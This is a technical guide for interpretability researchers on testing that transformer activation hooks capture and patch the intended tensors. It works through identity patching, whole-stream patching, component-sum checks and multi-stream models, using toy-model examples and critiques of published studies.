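When a model generates text, it first processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, called the prefill. Each later pass normally processes a single new token. The model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), these keys and values are the only way past activations affect the final logits.

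A hook runs on every pass. With a prompt of 20 tokens and five new tokens, it runs five times:

| Pass | Positions in the residual | Token that the model then generates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (the prompt) | First |
| 2 | 1 (first new token) | Second |
| 3 | 1 (second new token) | Third |
| 4 | 1 (third new token) | Fourth |
| 5 | 1 (fourth new token) | Fifth |

The model never processes the fifth new token, so it has no residual to capture. A hook that stores its output under one fixed name overwrites the prompt's residuals and ends up with only the fourth new token's. A hook that appends to a list keeps all the residuals, but index −1 holds the residual of a single new token instead of the prompt's residuals.

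A hook that writes activations can also overwrite those of newly generated tokens, because it runs on every pass. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, patched activations from one prompt into another and then let the model generate a full answer. The hook changes activations only when the input is longer than one token, so it skips the later passes, which each process one new token. Without this condition, a hook that copies as many positions as the two tensors have in common would give every new token the residual of the stored prompt's first token.

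Checking the length works for ordinary generation, but some engines process a long prompt in several chunks or verify several proposed tokens in one pass. In those cases, the hook has to select what to replace using each token's position in the full text.

To test a generation hook, the researcher can write the prompt's own activations back during the prefill and compare the logits at every step, not just the generated text.

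**An accidental identity patch.** Senthil Kumar's experiment also shows why such a control matters. Senthil Kumar ran Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, on prompts with checkable constraints such as "no commas". When a model met a constraint in only one mode, Senthil Kumar copied activations from the successful prompt's prefill into the failing run and regenerated the answer. On average, 14% to 58% of the patches restored the constraint, depending on the model and the type of constraint. Senthil Kumar interprets this as evidence about how much of the relevant information the model encodes before it starts thinking.

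However, in the paper's printed templates, the thinking-off prompt is the thinking-on prompt with an empty thinking block added at the end. In a causal model, the tokens that both prompts share therefore have the same activations. The patch covers only these positions, so it should be an identity patch, which writes back the values already there, apart from rounding.

If so, the restored answers can't show that the patch transferred information. Rounding might explain some of them, since the two prompts differ in length and the answers could run to 4,096 tokens. Khatri's batch-size tests showed how quickly rounding differences can change the generated text. The patched runs might also have differed from the original ones in some setting. The restoration rates for attention, MLP and residual patches were within 1.2 percentage points of each other in every comparison, which is consistent with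 the patch itself doing very little. Regenerating the failed answers without a patch would show how many recover anyway.

### Hooks that never fire

A hook that never fires passes identity patching, just as it passes the no-op test, and so does one whose edit never reaches the model. This can happen in several ways:

- The hook is on a container. In PyTorch, the list that holds a model's blocks is itself a module, but the model never runs it as one.
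- The model uses a module's weights directly instead of calling the module. PyTorch's standard attention module does this with its output projection, so a hook on that projection never runs.
- The hook edits a copy, for instance after `output.clone()`, and doesn't return it.

A counter inside the hook detects the first two cases. It should read 1 after an ordinary forward pass. In the third case, the counter reads 1 but the edit has no effect.

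A hook that reads from and writes to the same wrong place also passes identity patching, because the test only shows that storing the value didn't change it. If a researcher wants the residual after block 2 but hooks the block's MLP, the hook captures (1, 3) and writes (1, 3) back. The model then adds it to (0, 4) as usual and gets (1, 7), so the output doesn't change.

The simplest way to test whether a write reaches the model is to write a much different value and check that the logits change. One of nnterp's load-time tests does this.

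If the residual is doubled after the last block, the final norm would cancel the change. In a LayerNorm model, it would also cancel a constant added to every coordinate. Adding a random vector of about the same magnitude as the residual avoids both problems. In the toy model, adding (10, 0) to the last residual gives (11, 7), and the logits change from (0.4, 0.7, 1.1) to (2.39, 0.38, 2.77).

Editing a single position also tests whether the hook indexes the right position. If a hook edits position 5 of a causal model, the logits at positions 0 to 4 should stay bitwise identical and those at position 5 should change. If the edit is made after the last block, only the logits at position 5 should change. An edit to one block's output should also leave the captured outputs of all earlier blocks unchanged.

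This test still doesn't show that the captured tensor is the residual stream, because a large edit to an attention output also changes the logits.

### Patching the whole stream from another prompt

A whole-stream patch runs the model on prompt A but replaces the residual stream at every position of one layer with prompt B's. Both prompts need the same number of tokens, the same positions and the same attention mask. The output logits should then match B's at every position.

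This follows from how a standard decoder works. Let X_k be the residual stream at all positions after block k, and F_k the computation of block k:

```
X_0     = embed(tokens)
X_(k+1) = F_(k+1)(X_k, positions, mask)
logits  = W_U * final_norm(X_L)
```

The tokens appear only in the first line. If the patch sets X_k to B's value, block k+1 receives the same input as when the model ran B, so it computes B's X_(k+1). The same argument applies to each remaining block, the final norm and the unembedding, so the logits must be B's, bit for bit if the setup is deterministic.

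The argument doesn't depend on where the norms are, so it also works for post-norm models. It does require replacing the residual at all positions, because attention in later blocks uses earlier tokens. Replacing only the last position would combine B's last residual with A's context.

The toy model shows how this test identifies a wrong tensor. Suppose that for a second one-token prompt, B, the residual before block 2's MLP is (4, 0) and the MLP adds (3, 1). The final residual is (7, 1), and B's logits are 2.8, 0.1 and 2.9. Running prompt A with different patches gives:

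| What the hook replaces | With A's own value | With B's value |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 2 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 2.8, 0.1, 2.9 |
| Output of block 2's MLP | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 1.46, 0.61, 2.06 |
| Nothing, because the hook never fires | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 |

All three hooks pass identity patching, but only the correct one reproduces B's logits. With the MLP hook, the model adds B's MLP output to A's stream, (0, 4) + (3, 1) = (3, 5), and the resulting logits match neither prompt's.

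The test also catches the 4.54 bug if it uses two batches of several different prompts. The old hook would patch only the first prompt in the batch, so the others would keep their original logits.

Prompts A and B should differ from the beginning. In a causal model, the residuals before the first difference are the same in both prompts, so the test can't show whether the hook replaced them. Most models start every prompt with the same token, so position 0 needs a separate test, such as a large edit to the residual there. The two prompts' logits without the hook should also differ clearly, because otherwise a hook that does nothing could nearly pass.

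Equal length means an equal number of tokens, not words. Garg and Beck patched between clean and corrupted versions of prompts and excluded pairs with different token counts. Padding the shorter prompt is not a good solution because the attention masks then differ. If A has two padding tokens at the start and B has none, A's mask still hides the first two positions in the patched run, although they now hold activations from real tokens in B.

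The test should include an early layer and check every position. At the first layer of Garg and Beck's ten-layer model, patching the corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect per position as patching the clean ones. By the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the position that makes the prediction. A hook that missed all the other positions might therefore seem to work at a late layer if the researcher compared only the final logits.

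**Interpolating between prompts.** Garg and Beck also mixed the two streams at all positions:

```
patched = clean + a * (corrupted - clean)
```

With a = 0 this is an identity patch, and with a = 1 it is a whole-stream patch, which should give the corrupted prompt's logits whichever layer is patched. They plotted the change in the logit divided by the change at a = 1. This ratio is 1 at a = 1 by definition, even if the hook is faulty, so the undivided change is the one to check. At a = 1, it should equal the difference in that logit between the two unpatched runs.

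The formula can also introduce rounding errors. Suppose a coordinate is 300 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run. In bf16, the difference, −299.5, rounds to −300, and adding it to 300 gives 0 instead of 0.5. Copying the stored stream directly avoids this.

**Generating after the patch.** A whole-stream patch during the prefill reproduces B's logits for the prompt, including those for the first new token, but generally not the rest of B's answer. If the patch is after block 10, blocks 1 to 10 have already cached keys and values from A. New tokens attend to these in the first ten blocks and to B's keys and values in the later ones, so a divergence after the first token isn't necessarily a bug. For an exact match, the earlier blocks' cached keys and values must also come from B.

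### Running only the remaining blocks

Another way to test a captured residual is to start the model from it. TransformerLens' HookedTransformer has an option called `start_at_layer` that skips the embedding and all earlier blocks. Its input is the residual stream before the chosen block, with shape [batch, positions, width]. TransformerLens numbers the blocks from 0, so this code runs block `k` and everything after it:

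```
own, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
x = cache["resid_pre", k].clone()
again = model(x, start_at_layer=k)
error = (again - own).abs().max()
```

The model runs the remaining blocks on the captured tensor, then applies the final norm, the unembedding and any softcap. The resulting logits should match the original ones. Identity patching can pass just because a write hook failed to fire, but this test can't. The captured tensor is the only source of information about the text, so an error in it will make the logits wrong.

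Running the model from the capture with `start_at_layer` also detects shifted layer labels better than a whole-stream patch does. A whole-stream patch works at every layer, so it passes even if the code reads and writes block 13 under the label "block 12". With `start_at_layer`, the capture has to be the correct input for the block that runs next. In the toy model, suppose a researcher starts at block 2 but passes the embedding, (1, 1), instead of the correct input, (3, 3). If block 2 adds the same vectors as before, the final residual is (−1, 5) and the logits are −0.55, 0.69 and 0.14, so the model predicts B instead of C.

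If the logits don't match, the `stop_at_layer` option can help find the cause. Running the model with `stop_at_layer=k` returns the residual stream before block `k` without using the capture hook. Comparing this with `x` shows whether the problem is in the capture or the continuation.

Writing back a correct capture can still change the logits if the continued run lacks other inputs. TransformerLens normally works out the attention mask from the tokens, but with `start_at_layer` it has no tokens. For left-padded prompts or runs with a key-value cache, the researcher has to pass the mask explicitly. Otherwise, real tokens can attend to padding. Unpadded prompts run without a cache don't need an explicit mask.

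In libraries without such an option, a whole-stream patch has the same effect. The earlier blocks still run on prompt A, but the patch discards their output. The researcher can also test the layer labels by reading the stream from one place and writing it back at another that should hold the same values. For example, entry 12 of the Hugging Face hidden-state list should work as the output of module 11.

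### Models where the stream is not enough

The whole-stream test relies on the residual stream being the only thing that carries information about the prompt from one block to the next, but some models have other routes.

**Shared keys and values.** To save memory, some models, such as Google's Gemma 3n, let later blocks reuse the keys and values of an earlier one. Suppose block 20 reuses block 10's keys and values. If a researcher patches prompt B's stream into a run on prompt A after block 15, block 20 receives B's stream but still attends to A's keys and values. The logits then match neither prompt, even though the hook is correct. A patch before block 10 works because block 10 then computes its keys and values from B. A patch after block 20 also works if no later block reuses anything. A test that fails only in a range of middle layers may be due to this design.

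**Token information at later layers.** Gemma 3n also gives each block a separate embedding of the current token. After a whole-stream patch, these embeddings still come from prompt A. Models with direct connections from early layers to late ones have the same problem.

**Encoder–decoder models.** Each decoder block also reads the output of an encoder, which processes a separate input. A patch between two decoder prompts works only if both prompts use the same encoder output. Some vision-language models pass image information to their blocks in a similar way.

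**Position embeddings outside the stream.** In "shortformer" models, the position embeddings go directly to attention instead of into the residual stream. Patching the whole stream still works if the positions match, but a run with `start_at_layer` also needs the position embeddings, which TransformerLens accepts as a separate argument.

In all these models, identity patching should still leave the logits unchanged, because the other inputs come from the same prompt. For a whole-stream patch, the researcher also has to save the additional inputs from B and use them to replace A's. The same goes for engines that split the residual stream into two tensors, where replacing only one would combine a tensor from B with one from A.

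## Checking that component outputs add up to the residual

Logit recovery and identity patching test captures of the residual stream, but many studies also capture what each attention layer and MLP adds to it. The component-sum check tests these component outputs by adding them to the embedding and comparing the total with a separately captured residual.

### The identity

Let x_0 be the residual stream entering the first block, x_k the stream after block k, and a_k and m_k the outputs of that block's attention layer and MLP. In a pre-norm model, each block computes:

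```
x_k = x_(k-1) + a_k + m_k
```

Replacing x_(k-1) with its own formula, and so on down to x_0, gives:

```
x_k = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + ... + (a_k + m_k)
```

For the toy model's last residual, the sum is (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 2) + (−3, 1) + (1, 3) = (1, 7).

The first formula leads to a per-block check and the second to a cumulative one. This code runs both on captures from a single forward pass:

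```
total = x[0]
for k in range(1, n_blocks + 1):
    block_sum = (x[k-1] + a[k]) + m[k]
    total     = (total + a[k]) + m[k]
    print(k, (block_sum - x[k]).abs().max(), (total - x[k]).abs().max())
```

The residuals should come from hooks on the blocks, because the last entry of the Hugging Face hidden-state list is usually normalised.

The code adds the tensors in the same order as the model. If the model performs each addition as a separate operation, both errors should be exactly zero, even in bf16. An engine that merges an addition with the next norm may round differently, so the check needs a tolerance in that case.

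### Finding the faulty capture

The two checks respond differently to a faulty component and a faulty residual. In the toy model, suppose a hook returns (0, 0) for block 1's MLP instead of (0, 2), or the capture after block 1 is (9, 9) instead of (3, 3). Subtracting the captured residual from the sum gives these errors:

| Faulty capture | Per-block, block 1 | Per-block, block 2 | Cumulative, after block 1 | Cumulative, after block 2 |
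|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output of block 1 | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Residual after block 1 | (−6, −6) | (6, 6) | (−6, −6) | (0, 0) |

If the captured MLP output in block 5 is wrong, for example, the per-block check fails only at block 5, while the cumulative check fails at block 5 and every later block. If the captured residual after block 5 is wrong instead, the per-block check fails at blocks 5 and 6 with opposite errors, and the cumulative check fails only at block 5.

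Comparing x_(k-1) + a_k with the residual between attention and the MLP detects swapped labels for attention and MLP outputs. In block 1 of the toy model, that residual is (3, 1), but adding the mislabeled MLP output to the embedding gives (1, 3). A check at the end of each block can't detect the swap, because the sum of the two outputs stays the same.

The hook name `attn.hook_out` in TransformerLens is ambiguous, and the check also shows which tensor it captures. If the hook captures the attention output, (2, 0), adding the embedding and the MLP output gives the correct (3, 3). If it captures the residual, (3, 1), the total is (4, 4).

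### Sums that are true by construction

Some versions of this check can't fail. A script might calculate each block's output as the difference between two captured residuals, then add up the differences:

```
x_0 + (x_1 - x_0) + (x_2 - x_1) = x_2
```

The middle residual cancels, so its value doesn't affect the total. If the toy model's (3, 3) is replaced by (9, 9), the script calculates (8, 8) for block 1 and (−8, −2) for block 2 instead of the correct (2, 2) and (−2, 4). The total is still (1, 1) + (8, 8) + (−8, −2) = (1, 7). Subtracting residuals is a reasonable way to measure what a block wrote, but testing the captures requires separate hooks on the components.

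A remainder term has the same problem. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows the code for the `incl_remainder` option, which adds an entry to the end of a list of attention-head outputs. This entry is the residual minus the head outputs, so the list always adds up to the residual. If a faulty hook returned zeros for one head, the remainder would include that head's real output.

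Adding 1 to one captured component and rerunning the check shows whether the check can fail. The error should rise to about 1 in the affected block.

### A published check and its results

Few interpretability papers report a component-sum check in as much detail as Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. This preprint looks for a direction in the residual stream that separates true from false statements, and compares how attention layers and MLPs contribute to it in 14 small models. Hooks captured the attention and MLP outputs, and the code compared their sum with the change in the residual:

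```
relative error = |(a_k + m_k) - (x_k - x_(k-1))| / |x_k - x_(k-1)|
```

In fp32, the median over sentences and layers was about 1e-7, ranging from 0.65e-7 to 1.23e-7 across the paper's runs. These values are about the size of a single fp32 rounding step. If the check failed, the program stopped instead of printing a warning.

Vicidomini used the median because the relative error becomes very large where a block adds almost nothing. If the residual changes by 0.000001 and rounding causes an error of the same size, the relative error is 100% even though both captures are correct.

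The median can also hide real faults. In a model with 28 blocks, 13 blocks could have completely wrong captures without raising the overall median above the level of rounding error. Taking a separate median for each block would reveal them. Dividing by the size of the residual instead of the size of its change also avoids very small denominators, but then a large coordinate can hide errors in the other coordinates.

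In the original study, the check failed at one block, block 27. The paper attributes the large error to a near-zero change in the residual and excludes the block from its interpretation. But if the model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the first part of the paper uses, block 27 is the last of 28. If the code took its residuals from the Hugging Face list, the check would fail at this block because the last entry is already normalised. The paper's search over 29 layers matches the length of that list. Hooking the last block directly would show which explanation is right.

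The check can fail in bf16 even when every capture is correct. Suppose a coordinate of the residual is 300 and attention adds 2.5. Near 300, bf16 values are 2 apart, so the model rounds 302.5 to 302. The stored residual is off by less than 0.2%, but the captured change is 2 instead of 2.5, an error of 20%. Vicidomini therefore ran all component analyses in fp32, which limited the study to models with fewer than four billion parameters.

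Adding the components to the earlier residual in the model's own order avoids this false alarm, because 300 + 2.5 also rounds to 302. But bf16 makes the check less sensitive. If the correct output were 0.5 and the hook returned 0, both sums would be 300 in bf16, so the check would pass.

### When correct captures don't add up

Some models change a component's output before adding it to the stream, or add other terms:

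| What the model does | What to add up |
|---|---|
| Normalises each component's output (Gemma 2 and 3, OLMo 2) | The output of that norm |
| Multiplies component outputs by a constant (Granite) | The multiplied outputs |
| Scales the embedding | The scaled embedding |
| Adds position embeddings to the stream (GPT-2) | Both embeddings |
| Adds a bias after combining the heads | The head outputs and the bias |
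| Runs attention and the MLP in parallel (Phi-2) | Both outputs, checked only at the end of the block |

**Normalised outputs.** Gemma 2 has a norm before and after each component, and it adds the second norm's output to the residual. When Vicidomini hooked the attention and MLP modules, the median relative error was 0.94, close to the error of 1 that capturing zeros would give. Hooking the norms after those modules reduced the median to 8.0e-8.

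Suppose block 2's MLP in a Gemma-style toy model computes (0.1, 0.1). Dividing by the root mean square, 0.1, gives (1, 1), and multiplying by a gain of (1, 3) gives the usual (1, 3). A hook on the MLP itself would capture (0.1, 0.1), so the total would be (0.1, 4.1) instead of (1, 7).

In Gemma 2, `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the attention output, but in Llama and Qwen, the module with that name normalises the MLP input. Vicidomini therefore recognised Gemma's design by its separate norms before and after the MLP. OLMo 2 needs a different rule because it normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP but not their inputs.

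In Gemma 2, a hook that sets a component's output to zero can stay on the module, because the RMSNorm after it maps a zero vector to zero. The same study could therefore reuse its code for removing components, but it had to move the hooks that read their outputs.

IBM's Granite models multiply both component outputs by a constant before adding them to the residual. If the constant were 0.5 in the toy model, hooks on block 1's components would capture (4, 0) and (0, 4), and adding these to the incoming residual would give (5, 5) instead of (3, 3). Vicidomini included the multiplier and measured an error of 1.2e-7 on two Granite models. A missing multiplier is easy to recognise because the change in the residual is the same fraction of the component sum at every coordinate, block and prompt.

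GPT-2 adds a position embedding, a separate vector for each position, to the token embedding. In the toy model, (1, 1) could be a token embedding of (0.5, 1) plus a position embedding of (0.5, 0). Rotary embeddings don't need a term in the sum because they act inside attention. A sum that starts from the residual stream entering the first block already includes any scaling or position embedding, but it doesn't test whether the embedding captures are correct.

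Phi-2 uses parallel blocks, in which attention and the MLP read the same input and the block then adds both outputs to the residual. The check still works for the whole block, but the model never produces a residual with only the attention output added, so a script that calculates one has no captured value to compare it with.

### Heads, neurons and experts

In the toy model, block 1's attention output, (2, 0), might come from two heads and an output bias:

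| Part | Vector |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Head 2 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Output bias | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Total | (2, 0) |

Adding only the heads gives (1.75, −0.25). The missing bias causes the same error for every token and prompt, so it is easy to identify.

TransformerLens has several functions for splitting the residual:

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `decompose_resid` | Token embedding, position embedding, and each attention and MLP output |
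| `stack_head_results` | Each head's output, without the attention bias |
| `get_full_resid_decomposition` | Heads, neurons or whole MLP outputs, embeddings, and one entry for all remaining biases |
| `accumulated_resid` | The captured residuals themselves |

The first function is enough for a cumulative check:

```
parts = cache.decompose_resid(layer=-1)
error = (parts.sum(dim=0) - cache["resid_post", -1]).abs().max()
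```

The `layer` argument refers to a layer's input, so `layer=5` returns everything up to the residual before block 5. The sum is incomplete if `mode` is set to "attn" or "mlp", because each leaves out the other type of component. Adding the entries from `accumulated_resid` doesn't work either, because they are already running totals. In the toy model, that would give (1, 1) + (3, 3) + (1, 7) = (5, 11).

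The bias entry in the full decomposition depends on whether the MLPs are split into neurons. An MLP's neuron contributions add up to its output minus its bias, so the function adds the MLP biases to the bias entry when it lists neurons separately. Whole MLP outputs already include their biases, so when the function returns those instead, the bias entry contains only the attention biases, and adding the MLP biases again would count them twice.

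Splitting every MLP into neurons takes a lot of memory. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and storing one fp32 vector for each takes about 113 MB per token. If a study needs only one direction, the `project_output_onto` option calculates each neuron's contribution to it without creating the full vectors.

The head outputs need another correction in models like Gemma 2, which normalize the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. TransformerLens calculates the head outputs before this norm, from the values inside attention and the attention output matrix. To make them sum to what the model adds to the stream, the researcher has to divide each one by the root mean square of the whole attention output, then multiply by the norm's gain.

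In a mixture-of-experts model, the block-level check works as usual if the hook captures the combined output of the experts. Splitting that output into each expert's contribution requires the router's weights. If two experts return (0, 3) and (0, 0.5) with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their combined output is 0.6 × (0, 3) + 0.4 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 2). Adding the unweighted outputs would give (0, 3.5).

**Gates and values.** Vicidomini also split the MLP's response to a pair of true and false sentences. In many current models, each neuron multiplies a gate g by a value u before the output matrix. The difference between the two products has an exact split:

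```
g1*u1 - g2*u2 = (g1 - g2) * mean(u) + mean(g) * (u1 - u2)
```

If the gate is 3 for one sentence and 1 for the other, and the values are 4 and 2, the products differ by 12 − 2 = 10. The change in the gate times the average value accounts for 2 × 3 = 6, and the change in the value times the average gate accounts for 2 × 2 = 4. The measured relative error of this split was 7.4e-8. The split has no direct equivalent for a whole mixture-of-experts layer, because the two sentences can activate different experts.

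### Splitting the logits by component

The component outputs also add up to the logits if the scale of the final norm stays fixed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the only non-linear step in LayerNorm is the division by the standard deviation. Once the forward pass has determined that number, the rest is linear. For RMSNorm, with components c_1 to c_n and s for the root mean square of their sum:

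```
logits = W_U * (g * (c_1 + ... + c_n) / s)
       = W_U * (g * c_1 / s) + ... + W_U * (g * c_n / s)
```

In the toy model, s is 5 and the gain is (2, 0.5), so each component contributes as follows:

| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Block 1, attention (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Block 1, MLP (0, 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Block 2, attention (−3, 1) | −1.2 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
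| Block 2, MLP (1, 3) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The total matches the model's logits. Normalising each component by its own root mean square would instead give totals of 3.04, 2.10 and 5.14, so the separate component readings in *TriLens* don't add up to the logits.

For LayerNorm, the researcher subtracts each component's own mean, divides by the standard deviation of the full residual, and adds the norm's bias once at the end. In a model with a softcap, the contributions add up to the logits from before the softcap is applied.

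`logit_attrs` in TransformerLens uses the stored scale this way but doesn't apply the final norm's gain or any biases, so it needs weights with the norm folded into the unembedding. Adding the unembedding bias to the summed contributions should then give the processed model's logit.

A component's contribution to a logit can differ from the amount the logit changes when the component is removed, because removal also changes the normalization scale. Block 2's MLP contributes 0.3 to token B's logit, yet that logit is 0.7 with the MLP and 0.707 without it. Removing the MLP leaves a residual of (0, 4), whose root mean square is only 2.83, and dividing by this smaller scale makes up for the lost contribution.

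A researcher at Apollo Research trained a version of GPT-2 small in which the LayerNorm scale is constant. The researcher replaced the standard deviations in the LayerNorms with fixed averages, a few at a time, and continued training after each step. The final model had a loss of 3.014 on its training data, compared with 2.989 for a model that received similar training but kept its LayerNorms. In this version, removing the last MLP would change each logit by exactly the MLP's contribution to that logit. Removing an earlier component could still change what later components compute. The researcher also expects some of the model's internal mechanisms to differ from the original's.

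The same split works for reward models, which give a response a single score instead of predicting the next token. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library that multiplies each component output by the score layer's weights. The paper calls this decomposition exact, but the library omits the final norm when calculating the contributions. Nadaf describes the result as a small inconsistency.

If the toy model's score weights are (1, 1), the same as token C's unembedding row, the contributions without the norm are 2, 2, 2, −2 and 4. They add up to 8, but the real score is 1.1. Leaving out the norm also changes which component contributes most, from block 1's attention to block 2's MLP. Dividing by the scale alone would correct neither the total nor the ranking, because the gain differs between coordinates.

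Nadaf also compared contributions with the effects of patching components between good and bad responses. The mean rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027 in two reward models, where 1 means both methods rank the components identically. Each comparison used only one pair of responses, so the exact values are uncertain. Even a perfect component sum would not make the two measures agree, because patching also changes the scale and the outputs of later components.

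### Models with several residual streams

Some recent models replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Zhu and colleagues introduced this design, called hyper-connections, in 2024. *mHC* (2025) describes a more stable version from DeepSeek. *Motif 3* (2026) presents a language model that uses a modified form of this version with four streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses patching and ablation to study how parallel streams work.

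With n streams of width d, the state of one token is an n × d matrix X. *xHC* (2026) describes three mappings that each layer uses to read, write and mix the streams. Using q, p and R for them, the update is:

```
X_new = R * X + p * F(q * X)
```

The row q combines the streams into one input for F, which is an attention layer or MLP. The column p determines how much of F's output goes to each stream, and the n × n matrix R mixes the existing streams.

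Suppose the two streams are (3, 1) and (1, 3). R replaces each stream with 75% of itself plus 25% of the other, which gives (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). If the layer's output is (2, 0) and p is (1, 0.5), the new streams are (4.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 2.5). Adding the output directly to the first stream would give (5, 1), so the ordinary component-sum check would fail even with correct captures.

The correct check applies all three steps for each layer. In the cumulative version, every later R also mixes the earlier outputs:

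```
X_L = (R_L ... R_1) * X_0 + sum over k of (R_L ... R_(k+1)) * p_k * F_k
```

In *Motif 3*, the mappings depend on the token, so a researcher has to capture them at every position. A hook on a layer's input captures only the combination q * X, not the streams themselves.

**Adding the streams together.** The DeepSeek version offers a simpler check. It requires the entries of R to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Mixing then moves values between streams without changing their total, so only the layer outputs change it:

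```
total(X_new) = total(X) + sum(p) * F(q * X)
```

In the example, the streams add up to (4, 4) before the layer. The entries of p add up to 1.5, so the new total should be (4, 4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (7, 4), which matches (4.5, 1.5) + (2.5, 2.5). With a single stream, R is 1, as *mHC* notes, so the old stream passes through unchanged.

This shortcut doesn't work for the original hyper-connections, because nothing forces their columns to add up to 1. It can also be slightly off in the DeepSeek version, because the model calculates R by repeatedly rescaling its rows and columns. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that a finite number of repetitions doesn't make both exact. If every column added up to 1.001, the total would drift by about 6% over 60 layers. But if the columns are rescaled last, their sums are correct to within rounding. *KromHC* (2026) describes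 a related method, mHC-lite, which avoids the problem by building R as a weighted average of permutation matrices, whose rows and columns add up to 1. The full check uses the actual R, so it doesn't depend on these sums.

Adding the streams together also hides mistakes in their order, because swapping two streams leaves the total unchanged. A swap could still invalidate the results of a probe trained on one of them. This matters most in models like the one in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which trains different streams for different objectives.

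A partial check is possible even without a capture of the layer's output. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each write as a rank-1 update, so every stream receives a multiple of the same vector. In the example, subtracting R * X from the new streams leaves (2, 0) and (1, 0), which point in the same direction. If they didn't, and the difference was too large to be rounding error, at least one of the captured streams or the mixing matrix would be wrong.

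## Which errors each check catches and which pass all of them

The checks overlap, but each misses some errors. The table below applies when the capture hook returns nothing, the test batch has at least two different prompts, and the comparison covers every position. Logit recovery tests only the last block, so its column describes errors at that block, except in the row on middle layers.

| Error | No-op comparison | Logit recovery | Identity patching | Whole-stream patch | Component sum |
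|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook never fires | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Stale capture from another prompt | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Conditional |
| Middle layers shifted by one | Missed | Missed | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Double normalisation | Missed | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Caught |
| Overwritten capture | Missed | Conditional | Conditional | Caught | Caught |
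| Component output taken for the stream | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong batch element | Missed | Conditional | Conditional | Caught | Conditional |
| Wrong token position | Missed | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Wrong model weights | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong prompt format or missing start token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
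| Labels out of step with activations | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The no-op comparison misses every error in the table because it detects hooks that change the model, and none of these errors do. It is still necessary because other checks can miss such hooks. If a leftover hook sets one attention head to zero, the captured components still add up to the captured residual, and that residual still recovers the altered model's logits.

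### What the conditional results depend on

Both patching tests pass if the script reads and writes with the same shifted layer index. The component sum check fails if the component hooks use module names instead of the shifted list. In the toy model, the shifted list stores the embedding, (1, 1), under the label "block 1". Adding block 1's components to the embedding gives (3, 3), which differs from the stored value by (2, 2).

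If the component hooks are shifted too, the tensors under each label still come from the same block, so the per-block check passes, but the cumulative check can fail. Suppose everything labelled "block 1" comes from block 2, but the embedding comes from its own module. The sum is (1, 1) + (−3, 1) + (1, 3) = (−1, 5), while the captured residual is (1, 7), because the sum omits block 1's outputs.

A component sum doesn't detect a cache left over entirely from an earlier prompt, because the cached tensors all come from that prompt and still add up. Starting the sum from the current prompt's rows of the embedding matrix, instead of the cached embedding, exposes the error.

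**Double normalisation** occurs when the lens normalises a last residual that was already normalised. Logit recovery catches this only if the final norm's gains are unequal. The patching tests also need unequal gains, as well as a capture from the Hugging Face list and a write hook on the last block. The component sum doesn't use the final norm, so it compares (1, 7) with (0.2, 1.4) or (0.4, 0.7) and catches the error whatever the gains are.

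**Overwritten captures.** Logit recovery catches an overwritten capture if a later prompt overwrote it, but not if a later block did, because the last block's capture is then still correct. Identity patching usually catches both, but it misses them if the engine writes every block's output to the same memory and the hook stored a reference to that memory. The second run then puts the correct value there just before the write-back hook reads it, so the test passes. Cloning the whole cache before the second run prevents this false pass. Even without cloning, a whole-stream patch catches the error, because the hook returns prompt A's own stream instead of prompt B's.

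**Batch elements.** In nnsight, a library for reading and editing a model's internal values, a GPT-2 block's output is a plain tensor, but the attention layer returns a tuple. Code that takes item 0 of both gets the attention output for the whole batch but the residual for only the first prompt. PyTorch can still add the two, but the component sum is correct only for the first prompt. The component-sum check misses this error when the batch has one prompt. It also passes if all the hooks read from the same wrong prompt. Logit recovery can miss batch errors too if the code compares only the first prompt's logits.

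**Token positions.** Suppose a five-token prompt is followed by three padding tokens, and the script saves the activation at index −1. The recovered logits will match the model's logits at index −1 perfectly, even though that position is a padding token. This comparison catches the error only if the test finds the last real token separately, for instance from the attention mask. The patching tests and the component sum also pass if every index in them is wrong in the same way. None of the checks can catch the error if the capture keeps all positions and the analysis code later picks the wrong one.

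### Errors that leave the run consistent

Each check compares two quantities from the same model and the same tokens. Writing W for all the model's weights and t for the tokens, two of the checks rely on these identities:

```
logits(W, t) = W_U * final_norm(x_L(W, t))
x_k(W, t)    = x_0(W, t) + sum of component outputs up to block k
```

They hold for any weights and any tokens, and they don't involve the labels, so they can't detect a wrong W, a wrong t or wrong labels. The same is true of the no-op and patching tests. To catch these errors, a researcher needs information from outside the run.

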